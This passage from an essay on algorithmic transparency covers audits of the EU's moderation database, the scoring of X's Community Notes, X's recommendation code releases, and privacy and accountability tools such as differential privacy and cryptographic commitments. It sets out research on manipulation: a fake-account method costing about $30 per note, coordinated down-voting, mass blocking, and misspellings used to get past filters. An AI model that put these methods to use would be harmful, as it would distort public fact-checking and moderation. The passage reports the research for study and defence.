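Papaevangelou and Votta asked whether moderation differs between countries. In 439 million statements from four months, 99% of decisions applied across the whole EU or the slightly larger European Economic Area. Only TikTok, YouTube and X reported decisions for particular countries. Manual decisions tended to be slower, and TikTok's decisions specific to France took a median of more than 30 days.

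Researchers couldn't find out whether the platforms moderate some languages worse than others, because the language field is optional and all eight platforms left it blank. The platforms could presumably have filled it in from data they already had.

### Problems with the form itself

Some of the poor data comes from the form platforms have to fill in. When the database opened, the form had no "account" option for the type of content affected, so many platforms that suspended accounts chose "other" and typed in a label. The form also used the same field for the date content was created and the date a user opened an account. A gap of 400 days between that date and the moderation decision might therefore mean that a post stayed up for over a year, or that the platform promptly suspended an old account.

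The Commission revised the categories in July 2025. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) finds that they still overlap and fit platforms' rules poorly, and suggests that this may partly explain why platforms so often pick the catch-all category. The evidence for the poor fit is weaker than that for the overlap, because it depends on an automated classifier whose labels agreed only modestly with a human's.

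### Entries compared with the platforms' own totals

In July 2025 the EU also introduced a standard template for transparency reports. Platforms published the first reports using it in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*.

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared platforms' transparency reports with 630 million database entries from the second half of 2025. The table gives the number of decisions each platform took on its own initiative under its terms and conditions, and the two columns should match.

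| Platform | Entries in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| YouTube, without adverts | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| X | none | 20.87 million |

Facebook's two figures are close, but YouTube reported more than 170 times as many actions as it filed. Exempt spam could lawfully account for part of that gap, but nobody outside the company can tell how much because exempt decisions are not entered in the database.

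Snapchat had a gap in the other direction, which the exemption can't explain. It filed 1.76 million database entries for decisions prompted by people's notices of illegal content, but its report listed only 2,961 such decisions.

Platforms must file their moderation decisions in the EU database "without undue delay". X filed almost nothing for the first 56 days of the period. Its median delay was about 31 days, compared with about 18 for TikTok. Trujillo and his co-authors gave X's entries the lowest possible quality score, 1 out of 5, but gave its transparency report 4.67. They suspect that separate teams at X prepare the two.

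### Which questions the data could answer

The audits show that outsiders can use the database to find where a platform contradicts itself. Before 2023, they had no comparable list of decisions to check against a company's totals. If they trust the entries, they can also see roughly how quickly a platform files its decisions and how widely those decisions apply.

But the entries don't let an outsider check whether a platform treats similar cases the same way. A researcher who suspects that a platform removes breastfeeding videos but allows similar images in underwear adverts would need to compare the two. The database doesn't contain the removed videos, and it has no entries for adverts that stayed up.

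Changes over time are also hard to interpret. *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (2025) found no visible change in moderation around the 2024 European elections. Either the platforms hadn't adapted their moderation, or they had and the database entries didn't show it.

Readers also can't learn how often platforms make mistakes. Max Davy points out in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that counts of removals and appeals don't show whether moderation is accurate. The new transparency reports include some accuracy figures, but these can be baffling. YouTube reported that its automated systems' recall, the share of rule-breaking material they catch, was 0.15% for users' content and 99.96% for adverts. The first figure is so low that YouTube may have measured something else.

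Platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Entries in the database don't record reversals, so readers can't find out which kinds of decision tend to be wrong. A low reversal rate wouldn't prove that decisions were accurate, since many people never appeal.

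Even Appeals Centre Europe, which has a formal role in settling disputes between users and platforms out of court, often cannot see the missing content. In the vast majority of cases about suspended accounts, platforms are unable or unwilling to supply the content it needs for an independent review, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026).

In *Big data, small answers*, Groesch, Birrer and colleagues (2025) carried out the largest of these analyses, covering 3.52 billion statements from 20 months. They tried to explain how severe restrictions were, when platforms called content illegal and how fast they acted. They concluded that the database falls short of its objectives, and that its design would have made it do so even if every platform had filed perfectly. Approved researchers can ask platforms for the underlying content under Article 40 of the Act, but ordinary readers can't.

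### Could the entries help people evade moderation?

None of these audits reports anyone using the database to get past a filter. This is weak evidence that publishing the decisions is safe, because the auditors were studying data quality and weren't looking for evasion. Posts that get past a filter also don't appear in a database of restricted posts.

The contents of an entry are a better reason to think the risk is small. Reconstructing the invented office's rule took three records with exact inputs and scores, and these entries have neither. They also cover only content that the platform restricted. Suppose a filter removes every video that scores 0.8 or more for nudity. From a billion entries, an evader would learn that a billion videos reached the threshold, but nothing about what was in them. The database would also omit any video that scored 0.79 and stayed up.

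A scammer could learn a few useful things from the database. In its first 100 days, TikTok made 89% of its decisions on the day the content appeared, while YouTube took more than 30 days to make 71% of its decisions. He might prefer the slower platform, but the muddled dates make this comparison unreliable. He could also just time how long his own posts stay up. A careless employee might also reveal a banned phrase by typing it into a text field.

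Publishing the moderated content would let outsiders check the decisions, but it would also give people trying to evade the filter billions of labelled examples for training a copy of it. It would also republish whatever the platform had removed, including private images.

### Personal data

No leak of personal data from the database appears to have been reported either, though one could have happened without becoming public. The Commission regularly checks the entries for personal data and lets readers report any they find, and it might delete a name without announcing it.

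The text fields are the weak point, because an employee or a program can paste a username into any of them. In a consultation reply about the database, the Romanian digital rights group ApTI proposed software that would check each entry for names and identity numbers before a platform submits it.

Re-identifying someone without a name is easier on a platform that files fewer entries. In the first 100 days, TikTok filed about 1.8 million entries a day and LinkedIn about 380. Someone who knows which day a colleague's LinkedIn post disappeared has only a few hundred entries to search, or fewer if they also know when it was posted, and might learn that LinkedIn had classed the post as a scam. The fashion retailer Zalando filed nine entries in the whole period, so a trader who knew that a competitor's listing had disappeared might find the entry at once.

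### What the affected user learns

A user who receives the private notice required by Article 17 knows much more than a reader of the database, because she also has the post. She can compare the post with the stated reason, change a word and try again. The notice is therefore more useful than the database entry, both to evaders and to honest users who want to follow the rules.

*Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) examines whether explaining post removals helps users follow the rules on Reddit, a site of discussion groups run largely by volunteer moderators. Some groups explain removals and others remove posts silently. The study used regression models on a sample of 32 million posts to compare what users did afterwards. Users who had received an explanation were less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from bots worked about as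 well as those from human moderators, which is encouraging for platforms that send millions of notices.

Nobody assigned the explanations at random, so groups that explain their decisions may differ in other ways that the models did not account for. Fewer removals could also mean that some users had learned to disguise their posts. This is probably a smaller factor on Reddit, where human moderators as well as filters check posts and would recognise many disguises.

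Users also learn to evade filters when the platform gives no explanation. In 2012 Instagram began blocking searches for some hashtags that promoted eating disorders, and anyone could discover a blocked tag by searching for it. Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016), in *#thyghgapp*, examined 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and found that users had switched to altered spellings, such as the one in the title (for "thigh gap"). The spellings grew more elaborate over time. These users could evade the filter without seeing the rule or a statement of reasons because they could quickly check whether a spelling worked.

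Some people evade moderation because they think it is wrong. Steen, Yurechko and Klug (2023) interviewed 19 TikTok creators for *You Can (Not) Say What You Want*, who described writing words such as "le$bean" for "lesbian" because they expected the filter to restrict videos they considered harmless. Their guesses about the filter may often have been mistaken. A clear notice could have helped them see when a disguise was unnecessary, but it could also have helped someone promoting eating disorders work out which words to misspell.

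## Moderation code and data made public: X

The EU database records billions of moderation decisions without the posts or the rules behind them. X, the social network formerly called Twitter, publishes far more about one of its systems, Community Notes. Users write and rate short corrections to misleading posts, and an algorithm decides which ones appear. Anyone can download the notes, the ratings and the code, and rerun the decisions. In 2023 X also released much of the code that ranks posts in its main feed, but outsiders could do much less with it.

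### How a note gets displayed

A note is usually one or two sentences with a link to a source. Other contributors rate it helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Twitter launched the scheme in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch and began showing notes under posts in November 2022. Meta has since adopted the same core algorithm.

X says it publishes the algorithm and the data so that anyone can audit them. The data appears after 48 hours and identifies contributors by codes instead of account names. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* that the data included 133 million ratings by 1.15 million people by June 2025. Each code links all of one person's ratings, so anyone who discovered whose code it was could estimate that person's political leaning.

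A large group could easily swing a majority vote, so the algorithm looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. It models each rating as

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the overall mean, i_u is how generous the rater is, and i_n is how helpful the note is. f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoints, which usually corresponds to left and right in politics. Without data on anyone's politics, the algorithm finds the values that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty is five times heavier on i_n than on f_n (0.15 compared with 0.03), so when a shared viewpoint can explain a note's support, the algorithm attributes most of the support to that viewpoint.

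X displays a note if i_n is above 0.40 and f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5. Suppose μ is 0.2, every rater is of average generosity, and the algorithm has already placed each rater at −0.5 or 0.5.

| Who rates the note | i_n | f_n | Displayed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only raters at 0.5, all "helpful" | 0.33 | 0.83 | no |
| Equal numbers: "helpful" at 0.5, "not helpful" at −0.5 | 0.26 | 0.89 | no |
| Equal numbers, all "helpful" | 0.70 | 0 | yes |

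The first note would stay below 0.40 even with ten thousand more ratings from the same side. If its supporters were more moderate, at 0.3, i_n would reach 0.50, but f_n would be 0.75, so the second rule would keep the note hidden.

X also requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the scale, and sometimes more. It locks a note's status after two weeks. In January 2025, only 7.9% of all notes had the status needed for display, and 88.1% were still waiting for more ratings or more agreement.

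### Notes written by AI

In 2025 X began letting developers enrol AI programs that write Community Notes. BetaNews' *X turns to AI-powered bots to write Community Notes to clarify posts* reports that these programs must earn permission to write notes and can lose it. Human contributors rate the AI-written notes, which are scored by the same algorithm as human-written ones. X has also tested letting human contributors request notes for an AI to draft.

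R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* used the public data to find that 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes from September 2025 to March 2026, or 7.4% of the total. X displayed 18.0% of them, compared with 8.9% of notes by people. These rates aren't directly comparable, because AI programs and people choose different posts to correct.

An AI writer can learn from the public data what gets a note displayed. Much of that is what X wants, such as neutral wording and good sources, so this is closer to compliance than to gaming. But the most common reason people gave for rating AI notes unhelpful was that the post didn't need a note. They gave this reason in 50.6% of unhelpful ratings of AI notes, compared with 42.4% of unhelpful ratings of notes by people.

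X hasn't published its criteria for enrolling AI writers or said who operates them or which models they use, according to R Street. The 24 AI accounts produced 13.9% of the notes with display status, so a bias shared by a few of them could affect many of the notes readers see.

### Can a group fake agreement?

In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) calculated how few resources a coordinated group would need to get a bad note displayed. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes at X.

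The attack has two stages. First, each fake account rates existing notes the way a person with a chosen viewpoint would, until the algorithm assigns it that viewpoint. Once the accounts are spread across the range of viewpoints, they all rate the target note "helpful", and the algorithm counts this as agreement between people who usually disagree.

The 48-hour delay stops an attacker from looking up the scores of new notes, so the researchers trained a small model on the public data to predict a note's scores from its text. In a simulation, 100 fake accounts each rated 100 notes by following these predictions, and ended up spread between −0.4 and 0.4.

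The researchers then took real notes less than two weeks old and calculated how many extra ratings each would need to pass 0.40. Among notes scoring below the median of 0.24, 7.0% needed fewer than ten if the fake accounts stayed within the range of viewpoints they had reached in the simulation, and 10.7% did if the accounts could reach the more extreme viewpoints that some real users hold. No note scoring below −0.05, the level at which X marks a note "not helpful", could pass with fewer than ten.

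The attack would cost roughly $30 a note, because ten accounts would need ten phone numbers at about $3 a month each, plus about 50 cents of labour for the ratings. Turning the text of all the published notes into data for the prediction model would cost at most $20. Selvam and colleagues saw no way to make that step much more expensive without making the scheme less open.

They also found that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's score. If the raters' values are fixed, the algorithm in effect plots each rating against the rater's viewpoint and fits a straight line. The note's score depends on the height of the line at viewpoint zero. Suppose everyone at −0.5 has rated a note "helpful" and then someone at −1 rates it "not helpful". The line drops at −1 and rises at zero, so the note's score goes up.

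The researchers tested this only in simulation, not on live notes. Their calculation left out X's other defences, which include looking for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes together and recalculating scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. It also left out the honest contributors who would see a bad note once it appeared and rate it down.

After this research, X added a safeguard. X asks randomly chosen contributors to rate notes, recalculates each note's score from those ratings alone, and holds the note back if the second score is much lower. If X sampled 1% of contributors, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts, which would raise the cost from $30 to about $3,000 a note. The safeguard still works if attackers know about it, because they can't choose whom X asks.

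### Voting good notes down

Truong and colleagues studied the opposite attack, in which people try to keep helpful notes hidden. They ran X's published code on simulated data with 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings. X's algorithm removes people whose ratings too often disagree with the final result. But when about 12% of raters voted down every helpful note, their votes shifted the results so far that this filter no longer caught them, and no helpful notes appeared.

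A group that targeted only notes with one political leaning had to make up about 20% of raters to suppress all those notes. When the other raters were polarised or chose notes by political side, a group as small as 5% could suppress nine in ten.

Suppressing most notes on one side of politics would take five percent of the real scheme's 1.15 million raters, or about 58,000 accounts, and fewer if many raters have stopped taking part. The $30 attack needs about ten accounts because it targets a single note. The simulation also assumed that every note has a true level of helpfulness, which nobody can observe.

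People have tried to suppress real notes. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) describes Shadow of Ezra, a channel on the messaging app Telegram with more than 160,000 subscribers. In March 2025 its owner asked them to rate down a note on one of his X posts. The post made a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy. The note had been rated helpful about three hours after someone proposed it, and lost that status about a day later. Reporters found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and one other.

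The appeal may not have caused the change, since notes can also lose their status as ordinary ratings come in. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) examined displayed notes that later disappeared and found that raters with dissimilar viewpoints tended to rate notes negatively, especially notes citing high-quality sources. This pattern looks more like partisanship than quality control, but partisans can behave this way without coordinating.

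### What else the open data revealed

Research on the public data has exposed weaknesses that X might not have disclosed itself. Truong and colleagues cite studies showing that notes took an average of 26 hours to appear, by which time most of a post's audience has usually seen it. In one study, 74% of misleading posts that had an accurate note never displayed it. The share of notes rated helpful fell from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025.

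*Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), a submission to the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, also measures these delays and says the analysis was possible only because X's data is open. It says public criticism of the delays led X to test a new scoring method in November 2025. Meta and TikTok run similar schemes but don't give researchers the data or algorithm, so Truong and colleagues had to use X's code to study a design all three share.

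Anyone can also check an individual decision, which the EU database doesn't allow, by reading the note, seeing how people rated it and recalculating its score.

### The recommendation code of 2023

On 31 March 2023 Twitter released much of the code behind its "For You" feed. Elon Musk, who had bought the company the year before, promised that outsiders would be able to work out "with reasonable accuracy" what users would probably see. According to Social Media Today, the company said it had excluded code that could compromise users' safety and privacy or its ability to fight bad actors.

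The system predicted how likely a user was to like, reply to or otherwise react to each post, multiplied each probability by a weight and added the results to get a score. Twitter published the weights in a separate file. A reply had 27 times the weight of a like, or 150 times if the post's author then engaged with it. Measured in likes, a 10% chance of a like would add 0.10 to a post's score, and a 1% chance of a reply would add 0.27. A post that started an argument could therefore score higher than one that pleased readers.

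The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us* warned that people could use this information to game the feed. It also pointed out that platforms often change their weights, so the table would be useful only while Twitter kept it up to date.

The release showed that Twitter multiplied the scores of authors with its paid blue checkmark by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. But it left out the trained models that produced the probabilities, many of their inputs and the data. Messing called the release "highly redacted" in *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* and doubted that readers could learn much from it. Readers could see that a reply counted as much as 27 likes, but couldn't calculate how likely a particular user was to reply.

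### The flaw in how blocks and reports counted

Within days, outsiders reported that many people acting together could damage an account by unfollowing, muting, blocking and reporting it, which would lower its reputation score. The US government's National Vulnerability Database lists the problem as *CVE-2023-29218*. The database initially rated the attack as easy to carry out, with no special access needed. According to the entry, people had used the attack in March and April 2023.

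The company disputed that this was a security flaw. It said that letting users block and report accounts, and having this affect ranking, was a "conscious design decision". In June 2023 MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains the CVE list, marked the entry as disputed.

The company had a point, since a feed that ignored blocks would keep showing people accounts they dislike. But blocks are only a proxy for unwanted content, and a plain count is the same whether a thousand strangers each found an account abusive or a thousand members of a chat group agreed to block it. Community Notes would discount a thousand ratings from one political side, and a ranking system could in principle treat blocks the same way. Outsiders couldn't tell whether Twitter already had such a protection, because it had withheld code for fighting bad actors.

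The dates suggest that publication was not the main cause of these attacks. Twitter released the code on the last day of March, so any attack earlier that month came before anyone could read it. People can organise mass blocking without seeing the code because they can reasonably guess that it works. The published code helped outsiders confirm that guess and raise the problem with the company and the public.

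### Later releases

Musk said in 2023 that the company would update its algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, but the public repository received only two substantive updates, in July 2023 and September 2025. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined the repository after the second update, when it held about 615,000 lines of code. They started from the finished feed and traced each decision back through the code to its source or to something X had not published.

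They found 13 places where running code depends on something missing from the release, including the ranking models and the criteria for selecting "evergreen" content. The release lists 30 ranking weights but sets them all to 0.0, and the real values are stored elsewhere. X therefore disclosed less about its weights in 2025 than in 2023.

The 2025 code no longer runs the explicit multipliers for paid accounts. The ranking model still receives an author's checkmark status as an input, but nobody outside X can tell whether the checkmark raises a post's score or by how much.

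Old code in a release can also mislead. Bekavac and Mayer found 36 references to missing settings, all in code from 2023 that the new feed never uses. Some belonged to filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. A careless auditor could have reported these filters as current.

On 20 January 2026, X published a rewritten system in a new repository, and Musk promised an update every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). A model based on Grok, the AI model from Musk's company xAI, now predicts users' reactions from their past behaviour. The January release still lacked the model's weights (its internal parameters) and training data, according to heise's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*. X's notes for its 15 May update (2026) describe a program that runs the ranking from start to finish.

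### Does the published code match what runs?

Outsiders who run the published code still can't confirm that X's feed uses the same version and settings. For this reason, Bekavac and Mayer limit their findings to the released code and recommend combining audits like theirs with tests of what real or simulated users see.

Community Notes is easier to check. X says it updates the public code when it deploys a new version of the scoring system. An outsider can run that code on the published ratings and compare the results with each note's published status. If X used a different rule, the two would often differ. The check can't reveal ratings that X left out of the data, but contributors could check whether their own are there.

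### Designing a rule to be public

Much of the difference between the two cases comes from when the company decided to publish. The code repository for Community Notes dates from 25 January 2021, the month the pilot began, so its designers had to assume from the start that attackers would read the rule. They therefore relied on defences that make an attack expensive even for someone who knows the rule. When an attack turned out to cost only about $30, X could raise that cost without hiding anything.

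Engineers had built the feed in private, and its code depended on internal services and settings that the company was unwilling to release. The company removed those parts before publishing the code, although they were the parts outsiders needed most. The published weights were useful to people who wanted more reach, but researchers couldn't use them to check how the feed had ranked a particular post.

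Some of this difference would remain even if X had planned from the start to publish the feed's code. Community Notes uses ratings that people submit to a public program, whereas the feed uses records of what they read, whom they mute and how long they look at a post. Publishing those records would reveal far more about people's lives, even if codes replaced their names. The feed also has to rank posts for each user, while Community Notes only has to decide whether a note appears, and the result is the same for everyone.

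AI makes the feed even harder to check. The 2025 code can attach labels from Grok to each post, such as "spam", "low quality" or a political leaning. According to a comment in the code, the political label doesn't affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts this. But the release doesn't define the labels. Even if X published Grok's instructions and weights, an auditor who ran Grok again on the same post might get a different label. X stores each post's original label, and an auditor would need it to find out why a filter removed the post.

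## Ways to give different readers different detail

X published the same files for auditors, rivals and spammers. An agency can instead use tiered access, which means giving the public, affected people, researchers and regulators different levels of detail. The invented benefits office might divide its material like this:

| Reader | What the reader wants to know | What the office could provide |
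|---|---|---|
| The public | Does the system exist, and how often is it wrong? | system description, list of inputs, error rates by group |
| An affected claimant | Why did the office hold my payment, and can I contest it? | her own record, the main reasons, and a change that would have altered the outcome |
| A vetted researcher | Does the office treat like cases alike? | individual records with scores but no names, for use in a secure room |
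| A regulator or court | Is the rule lawful, and does the office really use it? | the rule, the model file and any record, with names if necessary |

EU law already provides something like the last three tiers, though for different kinds of system.

### What an affected person can demand

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known in court as CK because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had weighted certain data about her equally, and sent her a score that suggested very good credit.

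An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought CK should receive her data, the mathematical formula and the value the company had given her for each factor. The expert thought she should also receive a list of the scores the same rule had produced over about a year, so that she could verify this information.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the company must give a woman whose credit it had assessed a brief, plain-language explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

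The invented office could do this in two sentences: "We held your payment because you had changed bank accounts twice and had last reported your income eight weeks ago. If you had reported a week later, or changed accounts only once, we would have paid without a check." This gives the claimant something to dispute without telling her the weights or the threshold. Claimants who pooled many such letters could still get closer to working out the rule, since explanations of this kind help with model extraction.

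The Court also ruled that a company can't refuse to give an explanation just because it thinks this would reveal a trade secret. It must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The Court held that EU law doesn't permit Austria's general rule against access in such cases.

The right covers fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. The case was about trade secrets and other people's data, so it doesn't settle what an agency may withhold to prevent gaming. EU data protection law separately lets legislatures restrict the right where this is necessary and proportionate to protect interests such as taxation and social security.

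### Researchers' access to platform data

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers two routes to data from the largest platforms. To get public data, they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep personal data secure and take only what they need, according to the European Commission (2025). To get internal data, they must also belong to a research institution, promise to publish their results free of charge and get approval from a national regulator.

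Vetted researchers could ask for the removed posts that the EU's moderation database leaves out. Their research must concern risks to society as a whole, so they can't request posts to settle one user's complaint.

Platforms have to publish catalogues of their data to help researchers decide what to request. Under the European Commission's detailed rules, these catalogues needn't be complete, and researchers may request data that isn't listed. If they could request only listed data, a platform could withhold a dataset by leaving it out.

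The scheme produced little at first. One team applied on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) describes how the Irish regulator, which handles requests about TikTok, rejected the application in February 2026, after about 80 working days, for failing five of seven conditions. Among other things, the team hadn't proved that its members qualified as vetted researchers or said enough about their commercial independence. Two members had taken part in a pilot of the scheme, so they probably understood the process better than most applicants.

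National regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). A Commission official quoted in Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) said that no researcher had yet obtained any data, but that the process was improving. Some of this delay is normal for a new procedure. Successful applicants can lose their access if the Irish regulator finds that they no longer meet the conditions, according to an article on the legal site Mondaq.

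The scheme also covers only about 25 services, each with more than 45 million users in the EU, according to conference notes by Bruns (2026), *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*. None of them is a public agency, so researchers who want tax or welfare records still depend on the agency's cooperation, as Elzayn and colleagues did with the IRS.

### The closed part of the EU's AI register

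The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, requires providers to register high-risk systems in an EU database. Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a non-public section, which only the European Commission and certain national authorities may see under Article 49(4) (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026).

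The closed section, which only officials can read, contains less detail than the public one. Providers leave out the short description of the system's data and logic that public entries include. Public bodies that use the systems leave out the summaries of their assessments of fundamental rights and data protection. Supervisors can demand the full documents separately, but the register is little help in deciding which systems to look at first.

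The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, keeping the closed section but shortening some public entries. A provider whose system is used in a high-risk area can decide that the system isn't itself high-risk, but must still register it. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the provider no longer has to summarise its reasons in the entry or list the countries where it offers the system. It must still name the legal condition it relies on and show its full assessment to authorities that ask.

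The regulation describes this as a simplification that doesn't reduce protection. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights groups, objects that outsiders will find it harder to check whether companies classify their systems correctly. It does welcome the defeat of a proposal to end registration of these systems. The groups have a good point about the deleted fields, because a list of countries and a summary of legal reasons would hardly help anyone evade a check. The only real argument for dropping these fields is that they take providers some time to fill in.

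Under the amendments, equality bodies and other rights watchdogs now request documents about high-risk systems from the authority that supervises the market, which must respond without undue delay. The watchdogs can still ask a company directly where other laws allow it.

It will be some time before anyone can judge how well the register works. According to Henning (2026), *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*, most duties for these systems now start on 2 December 2027, and the European Commission expects to open the register only in the second half of that year. The amendments didn't postpone the separate article on registration, so companies may technically have been required to register since August 2026, even though the database doesn't exist yet.

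### Does access for insiders weaken public accountability?

If only officials and approved researchers can see a rule, everyone else has to trust them. A regulator may have too few staff to examine what it receives, or may be reluctant to embarrass another part of the same government. A claimant's lawyer can't challenge an unlawful input she doesn't know about.

In The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires*, the data scientist Eli Talbert argues that telling everyone the rule teaches people how to evade it. He points to businesses that help people raise their credit scores without becoming more creditworthy, and others that tune web pages for search engines without making them more informative. He would restrict disclosure to regulators, auditors and qualified researchers when the rule relies on a loose proxy and people have both strong incentives and the technical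 ability to game it.

He responds to the objection that regulators may fail to act by arguing that public disclosure only passes their job to people who aren't accountable for the outcome. He would rather give auditors more power and people stronger rights to challenge decisions. His model for research access is the US Census Bureau's secure data centres, where researchers can analyse sensitive records that the bureau doesn't release.

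The earlier cases support both sides. Researchers with inside access found the racial gap in American tax audits, but a charity found the disparities in the DWP's model and reporters found those in Rotterdam's.

Talbert would also have companies report disparities between groups to regulators instead of the public, but his argument about gaming doesn't require this. A fraudster who learns that a model refers older people more often still doesn't know which entry on his form to change. Voters and journalists, however, can use the figure to ask why it happens.

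### Making published records less precise

An office can also protect its rule, or the people in its records, by changing the form in which it publishes them.

One method is to publish scores in bands, so that the sample record gives "70–79" instead of 72. A reader could then no longer calculate the weights exactly from a handful of cases, but with many records could still estimate them by finding where claims move from one band to the next. Under version 2.1, a claimant with two changes of bank moves from the 60–69 band to the 70–79 band when her income report goes from seven weeks old to eight. A claimant with no changes makes the same move between 17 and 18 weeks. Two changes of bank therefore add about as much to the score as ten weeks of report age, so one adds about as much as five weeks, which is the true ratio. Banding also prevents an honest outsider from checking the office's arithmetic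 in a single case.

Delaying publication protects a rule only if the office changes the rule before the records come out. An office that adopts new weights each January and publishes the old ones in February shows evaders only last year's rule. Releasing records six months late hides very little if the weights stay the same for several years. A delay can also harm claimants, who may not hear about a fault until after the deadline for an appeal.

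Publishing a retired model gives outsiders a complete model to test, as reporters did in Rotterdam, without releasing the current one. But evaders can learn most of the current model's rules if the two are closely similar, and the outsiders' findings may no longer apply if they are very different. The retired model can also still leak information about the people whose data the office used to train it.

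Aggregate figures hide individual cases, so readers can't use them to check a particular decision. Small totals can still expose someone. Suppose the office reports that it held 12 payments in a village, 11 of them to people under 65. A neighbour who knows that only one pensioner there gets this allowance can work out that the office held her payment.

The office could prevent this by adding random noise to every count before it publishes the figures. Laplace noise, the standard choice, makes small errors likely and large ones increasingly rare, at a rate set by a number called the scale. With a scale of 2, a true count of 12 might come out as 11.3 or 14.6. The errors average 2 in size, and 95% of them are smaller than 6.

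Suppose the neighbour knows about the 11 younger people and thinks there is a 50% chance that the pensioner is the twelfth. If the office publishes a count of 14, the odds that she is included rise by a factor of e^(1/2), or about 1.65, so he should put the probability at 62%. No published count could raise it above that. This kind of guarantee is called differential privacy.

An error of 2 is trivial in a count of 1,200 but large in a count of 12, so someone comparing two small groups might mistake noise for bias. Repeated publication also weakens the protection. If the office published the count of 12 a hundred times with fresh noise, the average would usually be within half a unit of the true figure. Noise does little to hide the rule, because a weight that affects thousands of claims still shows up in large totals.

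### Proving that the rule was fixed in advance

Suppose the office keeps its rule secret but shows it to a judge when a claimant sues. The judge needs to know that the office didn't rewrite the rule after the complaint arrived. In their 2017 article *Accountable Algorithms*, the computer scientist Joshua Kroll and six co-authors proposed using cryptographic commitments to prove this.

In January, the office puts its rule in a file, adds a long random number, and runs the result through a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters. The office publishes the string and keeps the file and the number secret. If the claimant sues in June, the office gives both to the judge, who repeats the calculation. If the result matches the published string, the file must be the one from January, because finding a different file that produces the same string is practically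 impossible unless somebody breaks the hash function.

The random number stops people from guessing the rule. Without it, if the two weights and the threshold are whole numbers from 0 to 100, there are only about a million possible rules, and a computer could quickly try them until one produced the published string.

A commitment alone doesn't show that the office applied the rule to a particular claim. Kroll and his co-authors propose adding a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. The office could prove that the committed rule, applied to the claimant's committed data, produced her outcome, and she could verify the proof without seeing the rule. Producing such a proof takes much more computing power than running the rule. It also can't show that the rule is fair or that the data is true, so an office applying an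 unlawful rule could still pass the check.

### Keeping some checks random

All these methods limit what an evader can learn. Random checks still work against someone who knows the whole rule.

Suppose the office has 100,000 claims and can check 1,000 of them. It checks the 800 claims with the highest scores and draws the other 200 at random from the remaining 99,200. A fraudster who keeps his score out of the top 800 faces a chance of 200 ÷ 99,200, or about 0.2%, of being picked. Even if the penalty is €10,000, his expected loss is only about €20, which will deter hardly anyone.

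The random checks are much more useful for detecting whether fraud has shifted to low-scoring claims. Suppose 1% of these claims are fraudulent, so inspectors expect to find 2 frauds in the random sample of 200. Then fraudsters learn the rule, the share rises to 4%, and inspectors find 8. If the share were still 1%, they would find 8 or more in only about one in a thousand samples. Each fraud in the sample represents about 500 among all low-scoring claims, so the office can estimate that it is missing roughly 4,000.

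Smaller changes take longer to detect. If the share rises only to 2%, the inspectors will find about 4 frauds in a draw, but they would find at least that many in one draw out of seven even if the share had not risen. Over twelve monthly draws, they would expect to find 48 frauds instead of 24, and chance is unlikely to explain a difference that large.

Getting this information means missing fraud the office would otherwise have caught. If 20% of the claims ranked 801st to 1,000th are fraudulent, the office misses about 40 fraudulent claims and finds 2 by checking random claims instead. Random checks also take up the time of people who gave no cause for suspicion, though no group is more likely than another to be selected.

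Outsiders may suspect that the office chose the 200 claims itself. To rule this out, the office could commit to a numbered list of claims before a public lottery draw, then use the winning numbers to select the 200.

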